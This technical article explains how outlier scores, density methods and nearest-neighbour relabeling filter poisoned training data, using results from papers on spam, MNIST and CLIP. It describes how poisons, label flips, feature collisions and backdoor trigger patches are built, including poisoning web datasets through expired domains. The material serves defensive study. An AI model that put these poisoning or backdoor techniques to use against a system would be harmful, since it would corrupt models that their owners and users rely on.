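# Anomaly detection on training inputs and embeddings as a defense against data poisoning

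## Data poisoning and the scores used to find poisoned points

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model makes more mistakes or learns a behavior the attacker has chosen. These examples are called poisons.

Data poisoning is practical because developers train on data they did not make and cannot fully check. Spam filters learn from emails that spammers write. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. Large image collections are often lists of links, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls the images at those links. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which $10 worth of expiring domains was enough to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset.

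One defense cleans the training data before training starts. The defender gives every example an outlier score, which measures how unusual the example is relative to a reference set, and then removes or relabels the examples whose score exceeds a threshold. The score and the threshold together make a filter. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists this kind of cleaning as one of six families of defense; the other five change the training procedure, inspect or repair the finished model, reconstruct the attacker's pattern, or screen inputs after deployment. A filter is the least demanding of these because the defender can leave the learning algorithm alone and needs just the training data and sometimes a small set of trusted data, meaning examples someone has checked and found clean.

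### Kinds of poison

Some attackers want the model to fail on everything. They can write their aim as one optimization problem nested inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ the set of poisons, $V$ a set of clean validation examples and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The inner problem is ordinary training on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for the poisons that maximize the trained model's error $L$ on clean data. In practice, the attacker calculates how the validation error would change if one poison moved slightly, moves it in the direction that increases the error fastest, retrains the model, and repeats.

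In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) drew 25 training points from each of two Gaussian clouds in the plane, confined every point to a square, and let the attacker place a single poison. The validation error rose as the poison moved away from the genuine data, so the poison ended up at the edge of the square, and only the boundary kept it from going further. This happens with a linear classifier because the loss on one point grows with the size of $w^\top x$, where $w$ is the vector of the classifier's weights, so an attacker with no limits on $x$ can make that loss as large as he likes. Optimized poisons of this sort are therefore easy to detect with an outlier score. They also take a lot of computation to produce, since the standard gradient method inverts a matrix, which takes time that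 grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Cinà and colleagues consider it an open question whether such attacks can seriously damage deep networks in practical settings.

A label flip is a much cruder attack in which the attacker changes only the label of a genuine example. Random flips do far less damage than well-chosen ones, but finding the best set to flip is NP-hard, so attackers use heuristics. The input of a flipped example remains ordinary.

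Clean-label poisons reverse the arrangement. The label looks correct to a human, and the attacker has slightly altered the input. Many of these attacks aim at one target: the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image $z$ and to behave normally otherwise. The classic recipe, feature collision, exploits the common practice of training a small classifier on top of a pretrained encoder $\phi$, the network that turns an example into a vector called its embedding. The attacker picks an image $x$ from the class into which $z$ should fall and solves

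$$\min_\delta\; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z) \rVert_2^2$$

while keeping the alteration $\delta$ small enough to escape notice. To a human, $x+\delta$ still looks like $x$ and has the right label. Its embedding, though, now sits next to that of $z$, and a classifier trained on embeddings learns to give that neighborhood the label of $x$. The trick depends on an encoder that stays fixed. Once training also updates the encoder, the two embeddings drift apart and the attack fails, so attackers who face a model trained from scratch use other methods, such as choosing alterations whose training gradients point the same way as the gradient of the attacker's own goal.

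A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. To plant one in an image classifier, the attacker pastes a patch $\Delta$ into some training images,

$$x_b = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x,$$

where the mask $m$ marks the pixels to overwrite and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. He usually relabels these images as the class he wants, though clean-label backdoors exist too. The model learns to connect patch and class. On ordinary inputs it keeps its accuracy, so the owner has nothing to notice. A trigger can also be a faint pattern spread over the whole image, or a real object such as a pair of sunglasses. How many poisons the attacker needs varies enormously. Huang and colleagues put the usual requirement for supervised classifiers at 1–10% of the training set, against 0.01% for CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text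 encoder together on captioned pictures from the web.

### The assumption behind every filter

As Cinà and colleagues explain, poisoned data must differ from the rest of the training data to affect training, so a defender can look for the difference. All filters rely on this reasoning.

The first step is hard to dispute, because the model learns nothing new from another clean-looking example with a clean-looking label. The second step has a gap, because the difference may lie in something the score does not measure. For instance, it may lie in the pairing of input and label when the score uses only the input, or in the embedding when the defender measures pixels.

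Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give a formal definition that makes the trouble easier to see. Let $p^+(x)$ be the probability density of normal data. The anomalies are the points where this density falls to some small threshold $\tau$ or below:

$$A = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

This definition covers harmless points as well as harmful ones. Among pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from another source, while a LaPerm is a rare but genuine breed of cat. Both have low density and the same methods find both, so a filter removes LaPerms along with dogs. It can also miss the dog, because a picture of a dog and one of a white cat may be closer in raw pixels than pictures of two cats.

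Ruff and colleagues also distinguish single anomalous points from group anomalies, which are sets of related points that are odd only when taken together. Poisoned points often come in groups. If an attacker pastes the same trigger into a hundred images and that trigger dominates the measured distance, the poisoned images become one another's neighbors and look like a small, normal cluster.

### The basic scores

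The simplest outlier score is the distance from an example to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the reference set $D$:

$$q_k(x) = d(x, x_{(k)})$$

Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim (2000), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, proposed ranking all points by this distance and declaring the top $n$ to be outliers. An older definition required the user to choose a radius and count the neighbors inside it, but a good radius is hard to guess. Some variants average the distances to all $k$ neighbors. The choice of $k$ determines how large a group of poisons must be to hide. If $k=5$ and the training set is its own reference set, six identical copies of one poison all score zero, because each has five neighbors at distance zero. If the reference set contains only trusted data, the copies don't lower each other's scores.

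Plain distance has trouble when some regions of the data are denser than others. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, introduced, replaces the distance with a ratio of densities. Write $k\text{-dist}(o)$ for the distance from $o$ to its $k$-th neighbor and $N_k(p)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbors of $p$. The computation takes three steps:

$$\text{reach}_k(p,o) = \max\{k\text{-dist}(o),\, d(p,o)\}$$

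$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \left( \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p,o) \right)^{-1}$$

$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

The first line is a distance with a minimum value, which damps random fluctuations among points that lie very close together. The second, the local reachability density, is one over the average of these distances. The third is the ratio of the density around $p$'s neighbors to the density around $p$. This ratio is close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster, whatever the cluster's density, and above 1 for points in sparser spots than their neighbors.

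Suppose one cluster has points 1 unit apart, another has points 0.1 apart, and a stray point lies 0.5 from the edge of the tight cluster. The stray point's nearest-neighbor distance (0.5) is smaller than that of every point in the loose cluster (1.0), so any distance threshold that flags it also flags them. With $k=1$, its LOF is 5, while theirs is 1. Later variants compute the density from $k\text{-dist}$ alone, or correct the ratio for the local dimension of the data.

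The Mahalanobis distance compares an example with one overall summary of the data, the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$q_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean in units of the data's own spread, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the data hardly vary. Without this scaling, a few features with wide ranges can dominate the distance. However, the score treats the data as a single cluster. If the data form two clusters, a point halfway between them is near the mean and scores low, even though no genuine example is near it. The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate, since it has 307,720 distinct entries for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

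Isolation Forest builds many trees, each of which splits the data at random values of random features until every point is alone. An unusual point tends to need few splits, so the method gives high anomaly scores to points with a small average depth, without computing distances. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) analyzes the method through this isolation depth and compares it with nearest-neighbor detectors.

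Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. For an input $x$ and output $x'$, the score is $\lVert x - x' \rVert$. In theory, a network trained on clean digits rebuilds clean digits well and strange images badly. Some versions also feed the label to the network.

The label vote compares an example's label with the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbors. If the two differ, the defender can delete the example or give it the neighbors' most common label. The share of neighbors whose label differs from the example's can serve as a graded score.

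### Why a flipped label can be invisible

Only the label vote inherently uses the label, while the other scores in their basic form use only the input. Ten points on a line illustrate the consequence. Class A has points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and class B has points at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The attacker changes the label of the point at 2 from A to B.

One score is a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor among all ten points. The point at 2 has neighbors at 1 and 3, so it scores 1, as it did before the attack. The points at 0, 4, 10 and 14 score 2 and the rest score 1, so the poisoned point is tied for least suspicious. Flipping its label also cannot change its score under LOF, Mahalanobis distance, Isolation Forest or the error of an autoencoder trained without labels, because none of these calculations uses the label.

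With the label vote and $k=3$, the flipped point's neighbors all belong to A, so the filter flags the point for its label of B. However, the vote works only where flipped points are a local minority. If the attacker flips the points at 1, 2 and 3, most of the neighbors of each are labeled B, and all three pass. The clean points at 0 and 4 have only flipped neighbors, so the filter flags both. If the defender relabels flagged points instead of deleting them, these two clean points also get the wrong label.

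A defender can also make a distance score take the label into account by fitting one detector per class, as Paudice and colleagues did, and comparing each new example with trusted examples that have the same label. In the ten-point example, the point at 2 is labeled B and its second-nearest B is 9 away, so the poisoned point stands out. But real classes overlap, and an example with a flipped label can lie close to its new class if it is near the border. Paudice and colleagues found label flips much harder to detect than optimized poisons, even with a detector for each class.

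Some training sets, such as CLIP's, pair each image with a free-text caption instead of a class label. Huang and colleagues point out that many existing methods for finding backdoored examples need class labels.

### Thresholds, false positives and base rates

A score only ranks the examples, so the defender must also decide which ones to remove. Two common ways are to remove the top $n$, which requires a guess at the number of poisons, and to set a threshold from trusted data. Paudice and colleagues compute the scores of the trusted examples, take the value below which a share $\alpha$ of them fall, and discard any new example that scores higher. With $\alpha$ at 99%, the false positive rate, which is the share of clean examples that the filter flags, should be about 1%. This estimate is reliable only if the trusted set is large and representative. With 100 trusted examples, for instance,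 the 99th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores. If the data used to fit the filter contains poisons, the attacker also influences the threshold.

Lowering the threshold catches more poisons but also flags more clean examples. The ROC curve plots the share of poisons caught against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean example, counting ties as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the poisons look more normal than the clean data, as six identical copies of one poison would under $q_5$.

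AUROC takes no account of how rare the poisons are, and in large datasets they can be very rare. Take one million training examples, of which the attacker has poisoned 0.01%, and a filter that catches 90% of the poisons at a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisons | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 clean examples | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter catches 90% of poisons at a 1% false positive rate. If the scores of poisoned and clean examples follow normal distributions of equal width, its AUROC, the usual measure, is about 0.995, which is excellent. Yet fewer than 1% of the 10,089 examples it flags are poisons. For poisons to make up half of the flagged examples, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

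The harm from these false positives depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. Deleting all 10,000 removes only 1% of the million training examples, but most of those deleted are rare, legitimate examples, such as LaPerm cats, and the model may get worse at such cases. Checking them by hand means reading about 112 examples for every poison found. Either way, ten poisons remain, and whether they are enough for the attacker depends on the attack, which detection statistics don't measure.

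### Distances in high dimension

A 28 by 28 image is a point in 784 dimensions, and distances behave oddly there. Take two independent points whose $d$ coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution. The difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance has mean $2d$ and, as a sum of $d$ independent terms, standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. Taking the square root gives a distance with mean about $\sqrt{2d}$ and standard deviation about

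$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2\sqrt{2d}} = 1.$$

The mean distance between points grows with the dimension, but the spread does not. In two dimensions the spread is roughly half the mean. At $d=784$ the mean is about 39.6 and the spread is about 2.5% of that, so nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, proves that the classical distance-based and density-based outlier scores of different points also become nearly equal as the dimension grows.

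A small trigger patch that adds 3 to each of nine coordinates moves each of those pixels by three standard deviations. The expected squared distance to a clean point rises from 1,568 to 1,649, and the distance from 39.6 to 40.6, a shift of one standard deviation in the distance. Measured on the nine pixels alone, the same patch would move the distance from about 4.2 to about 9.9. The change is harder to detect in the full distance because that also includes the variation in the other 775 pixels.

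Local scores can also stop being local. Kernel density estimation scores a point by adding up contributions from all training points, with the nearest counting most. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives that when all distances are similar, this score reduces to approximately the squared distance from the overall mean. The label vote has a different weakness in high dimensions, where a few points, called hubs, appear in the neighbor lists of a great many others. If a hub's label were flipped, the wrong label would be counted in all those neighborhoods.

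Nearest neighbors can still be useful on images. The calculation assumed 784 independent coordinates, but neighboring pixels in a real image are strongly related, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Real data often lie near a set of much lower dimension. If images of digits varied in only 15 independent directions, the same formula would give a spread of about 18% of the mean. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many high-dimensional datasets used in practice have low intrinsic dimension, and that nearest-neighbor classifiers stay reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data, where full concentration of distances would have reduced them to guessing. Neighbors can also keep their correct order when the contrast between distances is low. In *The Curse Revisited* (2021), the relative gap between the nearest and the furthest point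 shrinks to zero in every noisy setting considered, yet in some of those settings the nearest neighbor is still very likely the right one.

Defenders can compute a score in input space (raw pixels or word counts) or in feature space (the embeddings that a trained encoder assigns). A good encoder discards much of the pixel variation that can hide a signal. The choice of space also changes which poisons look anomalous. A successful feature-collision poison lies close to its original image in pixel space, surrounded by images with the same label, so none of the scores above flags it there. In the feature space that the attacker used, it lies beside the target, among examples of the target's class, and most of its neighbors have a different label. A label vote therefore flags it in that space, but a distance score that ignores labels still does not.

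## Distance and density scores on spam and handwritten digits

In a February 2018 paper, Paudice and colleagues tested five outlier scores in input space on two small problems, telling spam from ordinary email and telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. The paper is an early systematic attempt to measure how much of an attack's damage a filter can undo. Most of its experiments use poisoned points optimized against a linear classifier.

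### Why optimized poisons drift away from the data

In the two-Gaussian example, the class centers are at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and each class has variance 0.6 in both directions. The poison must lie within a square that runs from −4 to 4 on each axis. A poison point on the edge of that square is at least 2.5 units, or 3.2 standard deviations, from either center. Only about one genuine point in 180 lies that far out. If the poison point is labeled as the class on the opposite side, it can be 5.5 units, or 7.1 standard deviations, from the center of its supposed class.

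A calculation in one dimension shows what the attacker gains from distance. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of $wx$ and fits $w$ by least squares, so that $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2$. With 25 genuine points per class and the same centers and variance, the expected sums are $\sum xy = 50 \times 1.5 = 75$ and $\sum x^2 = 50 \times (1.5^2 + 0.6) = 142.5$. The attacker adds $p$ poisons at $-t$ and labels them $+1$:

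$$w = \frac{75 - pt}{142.5 + pt^2}$$

When $pt$ exceeds 75, $w$ turns negative and the classifier mislabels almost every point. At an ordinary distance of 1.5, the attacker needs more than 50 poisons, which is more than the whole genuine dataset. At a distance of 15 the attacker needs six, and at 76 one is enough. An attacker with few poisons and no limit on their values therefore places them far away.

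Paudice and colleagues adapted their attack from one by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), who showed in *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* that 20% poison raised the error of a Lasso classifier from 2% to 20%. Lasso is a linear method that pushes many of its weights to exactly zero. The adapted attack starts from the genuine examples that give the clean classifier the largest loss once their labels are flipped. It then moves them by the usual gradient steps until the validation error barely changes. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. He keeps each feature within its legal range but does not try to get past a filter.

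### One detector per class

The defense fits a separate outlier detector to the trusted examples of each class and sets the detector's threshold at a percentile of those examples' scores, such as the 99th. It then drops every new example that scores above the threshold for its labeled class and trains the classifier on the rest. Unlike some earlier defenses, it does not require the defender to guess the number of poisoned examples.

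Paudice and colleagues compared five detectors. In the table, $n$ is the number of trusted examples, $m$ the number of new examples, $d$ the number of features, and $s = 20$ the size of a random sample of trusted examples.

| Detector | Outlier score of a new example | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbor distance | Distance to the 5th nearest trusted example | $nmd$ |
| Fresh samples | Distance to the 5th nearest of 20 trusted examples, with a new sample for every new example | $smd$ |
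| Single sample | Distance to the nearest of 20 trusted examples, with one sample for all new examples | $smd$ |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a plane that separates the trusted examples from the origin | $md$ |
| LOF | Density around the 5 nearest neighbors, divided by density around the example | $n^2md$ |

With a few hundred examples, all of these scores are quick to compute. The differences in speed matter on large datasets, especially when the defender has no trusted data and must compare the dataset with itself. Sugiyama and Borgwardt proposed the single-sample score in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling* and timed it on 4.9 million records of network traffic. It took 3.5 seconds, while drawing a fresh sample for each point took about seven minutes, the k-th neighbor distance took 31 days, and LOF did not finish within two months. A single sample works because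 a real outlier is far from nearly every other point, including 20 picked at random. Accuracy across their datasets was highest with a sample of 20 and fell slightly as the sample grew.

Adding ink to an image or words to an email can never raise its outlier score under the one-class SVM that Paudice and colleagues used. Their SVM has no kernel, so the score is $\rho - w^\top x$, where $w$ is a sum of trusted examples with nonnegative coefficients and $\rho$ is a constant. Pixel intensities and word indicators are never negative, so $w$ has no negative entries either. The detector can therefore flag an input only for lacking features that are usual in the trusted examples.

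### Results against optimized poisons

The spam experiment used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. Paudice and colleagues kept 54 features, each recording whether a particular term occurs in the email, and removed duplicates. They trained the classifier on 200 emails, fitted the detectors on another 200 and gave the attacker 400 for validation. A poisoning level of 20% means the attacker added 40 poisons to the 200 training emails, so poisons made up a sixth of the resulting 240.

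The features are the 784 pixels of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier had 800 training images, the detectors 800 and the attacker 1,000. All figures below are mean test errors over ten random splits, with the threshold at the 99th percentile unless a row lists a different one.

| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
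|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| k-th neighbor distance | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Fresh samples | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| Single sample | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| One-class SVM | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| LOF | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.079 |
| LOF, 90th percentile | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.049 | 0.155 |

On Spambase, filtering by k-th neighbor distance gives an error of 0.114, with the same standard deviation, at every poisoning level from 0 to 20%. The filter almost certainly removed every poisoned point, since even a few left in the data would have changed these figures. The same holds for LOF. The one-class SVM did worst, possibly because it doesn't detect added words.

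The MNIST result looks more dramatic. The filter undoes about 90% of the added error, but the remaining error of 0.070 is still nearly twice the clean error of 0.039. With the filter, error rises to 0.062 with the first 5% of poison and changes little after that. Some poisons may have got through, or the regularization strength $\lambda$, which controls how hard training pushes the weights toward zero, may not suit the filtered data. Paudice and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on data that already contained the attacker's starting points. Classification error alone cannot separate these two explanations, which would require knowing the share of poisons caught.

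The unfiltered error of 0.391 also depends on how $\lambda$ is set. Paudice and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ however many poisons the attacker added, and they suspected that this caused the large variation between splits, a standard deviation of 0.160. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, tested this on other image pairs, including the digits 0 and 8, with 5,000 training images and up to 35% poison. The test error rose steeply under attack when they left out regularization or tuned $\lambda$ on clean data. It rose only moderately when they tuned $\lambda$ during the attack on a small trusted set, which led to larger values of $\lambda$ as the number of poisons increased. Attacking a classifier with a fixed $\lambda$ therefore exaggerates the damage, and probably did so here. The filter's advantage over a well-tuned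 classifier would be smaller than the drop from 0.391 to 0.070.

### LOF in 54 and 784 dimensions

LOF had the lowest error of all detectors on Spambase and the highest on MNIST. Paudice and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of estimating densities in high dimensions. This explanation is reasonable because LOF divides one density estimate by another, each calculated from five neighbors in a class with roughly 400 trusted images in 784 dimensions. If the true scores of most images are also nearly equal, as they tend to be in high dimensions, small estimation errors are enough to change their ranking.

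But the size of the reversal depends on the threshold. At the 99th percentile, LOF has an error of 0.079 and the k-th neighbor distance has 0.070, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation. At the 90th percentile, the gap is much larger, with errors of 0.155 for LOF and 0.079 for the k-th neighbor distance.

The 0.155 error at the 90th percentile is odd because that threshold removes every example that the 99th percentile removes, plus others, so it cannot let more poisons through. The extra error therefore suggests that losing clean images gives any surviving poisons more influence on the classifier. A defender who lowers the threshold to be safe can evidently increase the error. The standard deviation is 0.123, so a few very bad splits probably account for much of the average.

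Sugiyama and Borgwardt's comparison covers many more datasets, although it concerns ordinary outliers. In most datasets, they treated the smallest class as the outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-scoring examples are outliers and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Dataset | Features | k-th neighbor distance | LOF |
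|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Pima | 8 | 0.519 | 0.406 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.395 | 0.354 |
| Optdigits | 64 | 0.204 | 0.361 |
| Isolet | 617 | 0.380 | 0.274 |
| Mfeat | 649 | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| Synthetic Gaussian clusters | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.904 |

High dimension does not explain LOF's losses in this table, since LOF loses with 3 features and wins with 649. It also loses on Spambase, where it did best against poisons, and wins on Optdigits and Mfeat, which both contain handwritten digits.

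The definition of normal may matter more. For Optdigits and Mfeat, Sugiyama and Borgwardt mixed two similar classes into one set of normal examples, and LOF can adjust if one class is denser than the other. Paudice and colleagues fitted a separate detector to each class, which removes much of the reason to use a local density. If this explanation is right, LOF on MNIST has the noise of a density estimate without much of the benefit. The two papers' experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it, but they contradict the simple rule that density scores work in low dimensions and distances work in high dimensions.

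### Label flips get through

Paudice and colleagues then tested two attacks that could only flip labels. One chose examples at random, and the other chose those on which a clean classifier would have the largest squared error after the flip. The filter used the single-sample score with a threshold at the 99th percentile.

With 20% random flips on Spambase, the error was 0.180 without the filter and 0.149 with it. The filter removed a little under half of the added error, compared with about 95% for optimized poisons. Optimized poisons do more damage without the filter (0.195 against 0.180), but a defender who uses it should worry more about random flips, which cause a higher error (0.149 against 0.116) and require no computation or knowledge of the model.

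The filter worked against the chosen flips on MNIST but had limited success on Spambase. A likely reason is that the classes are better separated in MNIST. A 7 labeled 1 is usually some distance from genuine 1s, which are thin and look much alike. Spambase has 54 yes-or-no features, each recording whether an email contains a listed term, so the squared distance between two emails is the number of terms on which they differ. Two short emails that contain hardly any of these terms are close together whether or not they are spam, so flipping the label of one does not make it an outlier in its new class.

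One defense designed for wrong labels changes the loss function to compensate for an estimated rate of label errors. It partly mitigated random label flips on MNIST, but on Spambase it left the classifier with a higher average error than no defense. Nearest-neighbor relabeling checks labels more directly, by comparing each one with the labels of nearby points.

Paudice and colleagues conclude that more damaging attacks are easier to detect. The one-dimensional formula shows the same trade-off. Each poison contributes $t$ to the attacker's total, so a poison at an ordinary distance is hard to detect but does little damage, and the attacker needs many of them. The trade-off protects a defender only if the attacker cannot insert that many. Paudice and colleagues also call for attacks that take detection into account, since the optimized attack was not designed to evade it.

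### Beyond small linear problems

Optimized poisons drift away from genuine data because a linear classifier's response keeps growing with distance. A neural network's decision boundary can bend, so the most damaging place for a poison may be close to the genuine data. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) applied the same per-class defense, with fresh samples as the score, to neural networks that distinguish the digits 3 and 5. They generated the poisons with a second network, which they could reward only for damage or also for making the poisons look normal. Even when they rewarded only damage, the filter did not reject a very high share of the poisons. They suggest this is because the two digits are similar, so a poison that looks like a 3 but is labeled 5 is still near genuine 5s. Near-perfect filtering like that on Spambase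 should therefore not be expected for deep networks, even when the attacker ignores the filter.

Small training sets also make this kind of attack look stronger than it would be with more data. Muñoz-González and colleagues kept the poison at 20% and increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images, and the gap between the poisoned and clean classifiers narrowed. They caution that this applies only to attacks on overall accuracy. An attacker who wants one particular mistake or a backdoor can still succeed against a model with a large training set, and Paudice and colleagues tested neither kind of attack.

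The amount of trusted data is a more basic problem. In both of Paudice and colleagues' experiments, the defender had as many trusted examples as untrusted ones, from the same source, and could have discarded the untrusted data and trained on the trusted examples alone. Since 800 clean MNIST images give an error of about 0.037, another 800 from the same collection should give about the same, well below the best filters' 0.070. On Spambase, training on the 200 trusted emails should give an error of about 0.112, as good as filtering.

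A filter is worth having only when the untrusted data greatly outnumber the trusted data, so that discarding the untrusted data would greatly reduce accuracy. Paudice and colleagues proposed checking a small fraction of the data by hand for this situation, but their experiments do not test it. Having more classes adds to the difficulty because each class needs its own trusted examples. At the roughly 400 per class used for MNIST, a dataset with 1,000 classes would need about 400,000 checked images.

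## Relabeling by nearest neighbors against flipped labels

Since outlier scores miss many flipped labels, the label vote is the natural alternative. Engineers were using it decades before anyone worried about poisoning.

### Wilson's editing rule

Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, wanted a better nearest-neighbor classifier for problems such as reading handwriting or decoding hand-sent Morse. No one had tampered with his data, but classes overlap, and a single stray example can cause errors in a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example. His rule deletes every training example whose label differs from the most common label among its $K$ nearest neighbors. The classifier then gives each new input the label of the nearest remaining example.

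Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples around some point belongs to class 1. With $K=3$, the neighbors vote for class 1 with probability $q = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. An example of class 1 survives with probability $q$ and an example of class 2 with probability $1-q$, so the share of class 1 among the survivors is

$$p' = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

For $p = 0.9$, this gives $q = 0.972$ and $p' = 0.997$. The nearest-neighbor classifier is wrong on 18% of new inputs before editing and 10.3% afterwards. No classifier could be wrong on fewer than 10%.

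The same arithmetic applies when an attacker flips a random tenth of the labels deep inside a class. Editing deletes 97% of the flipped examples and 2.8% of the clean ones. But where most nearby labels are wrong, editing lowers the share of correct labels further, for example from $p = 0.4$ to $p' = 0.27$.

Wilson recommended $K=3$, because the error is then at most 14.9% above the best possible, and using 20 neighbors lowers that figure only to 6.6%. These results hold for very large samples, where the neighbors are so close that they all have the same $p$. He estimated that about $50K$ examples would be enough, but his test problems had a single input variable.

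### From deleting to relabeling

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, turned the vote into a defense against poisoning. For each training example $i$, the defender finds the $k$ nearest neighbors $N_k(i)$ by Euclidean distance and computes the share of the most common label among them:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{k} \max_{y} \bigl|\{j \in N_k(i) : y_j = y\}\bigr|$$

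If $c_i \ge \eta$, the example receives that label; otherwise it keeps its own. The threshold $\eta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes. Unlike Wilson's rule, this one keeps every example, and any learning algorithm can train on the result.

With two classes, the most common label among an example's neighbors always has at least half of the votes. Setting $\eta = 0.5$ therefore gives every example that label, whatever its own label was.

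Suppose fourteen points lie on a line at 1, 2, ..., 14, with the first seven in class A and the rest in class B. The attacker flips the labels of the points at 3 and 7 from A to B. The defender uses $k=4$ and $\eta=0.75$.

| Point | Label after the attack | Neighbors | Their labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B (flipped) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | A, A, A, A | Changed back to A |
| 6 | A | 4, 5, 7, 8 | A, A, B, B | Stays A |
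| 7 | B (flipped) | 5, 6, 8, 9 | A, A, B, B | Stays B |

No clean point changes its label. The flip deep inside class A disappears and the one at the boundary survives.

Paudice and colleagues expect this to be enough, because an aggressive attacker flips points far from the boundary. Their classifier minimizes the hinge loss, $\max\{0, 1 - y(w^\top x)\}$, which grows with a point's distance from the boundary on the wrong side. With the boundary at 7.5 and a slope of 1, the flipped point at 3 has a loss of 5.5 and the one at 7 has a loss of 1.5. The surviving flip would probably move the boundary by about one point.

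### The experiment and its parameters

They tested the method on three two-class problems: BreastCancer (30 features), MNIST reduced to the digits 1 and 7, and Spambase (54 features). Each of ten random splits had 100 points for training, 100 clean points for the defender to use for validation, and the rest for testing.

The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm and had his own validation set. He chose his flips greedily. At each step he tried flipping each remaining label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, and kept the flip that raised the validation loss most. Choosing 20 flips among 100 points takes 1,810 training runs, so the attack is practical only for small models that train quickly.

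With 20% of the labels flipped and no defense, the average test error grew by a factor of 2.8 on BreastCancer, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. After relabeling, the error was similar to the clean level on BreastCancer and Spambase and very slightly higher on MNIST. On Spambase, relabeling worked much better against label flips than the per-class outlier filter did, although the attacks, classifiers and training sets differed.

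The setup still favors the defender. He used $\eta = 0.5$ and chose $k$ by accuracy on a clean validation set as large as the training set. As with the outlier filters, he could have trained on the trusted examples alone. The attacker also optimized his flips against a classifier without the defense, so he had no reason to choose flips that the neighbors' vote would not reverse.

On BreastCancer, a larger $k$ worked better when there were many poisons, and a smaller $k$ was slightly better when there were few or none. With more neighbors voting, flipped labels are less likely to form a majority. If an attacker flips a random 20% of the labels deep inside a class, the wrong label wins 10.4% of the time with three neighbors but only 1.2% with eleven.

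The results were more sensitive to $\eta$. High values weakened the defense because fewer examples reached the threshold. With $k=10$ and the same 20% of labels flipped at random, at least six neighbors have the correct label in 97% of cases, but at least nine do in only 38%. A defender who raises $\eta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 to protect clean labels would leave most of the flips in place.

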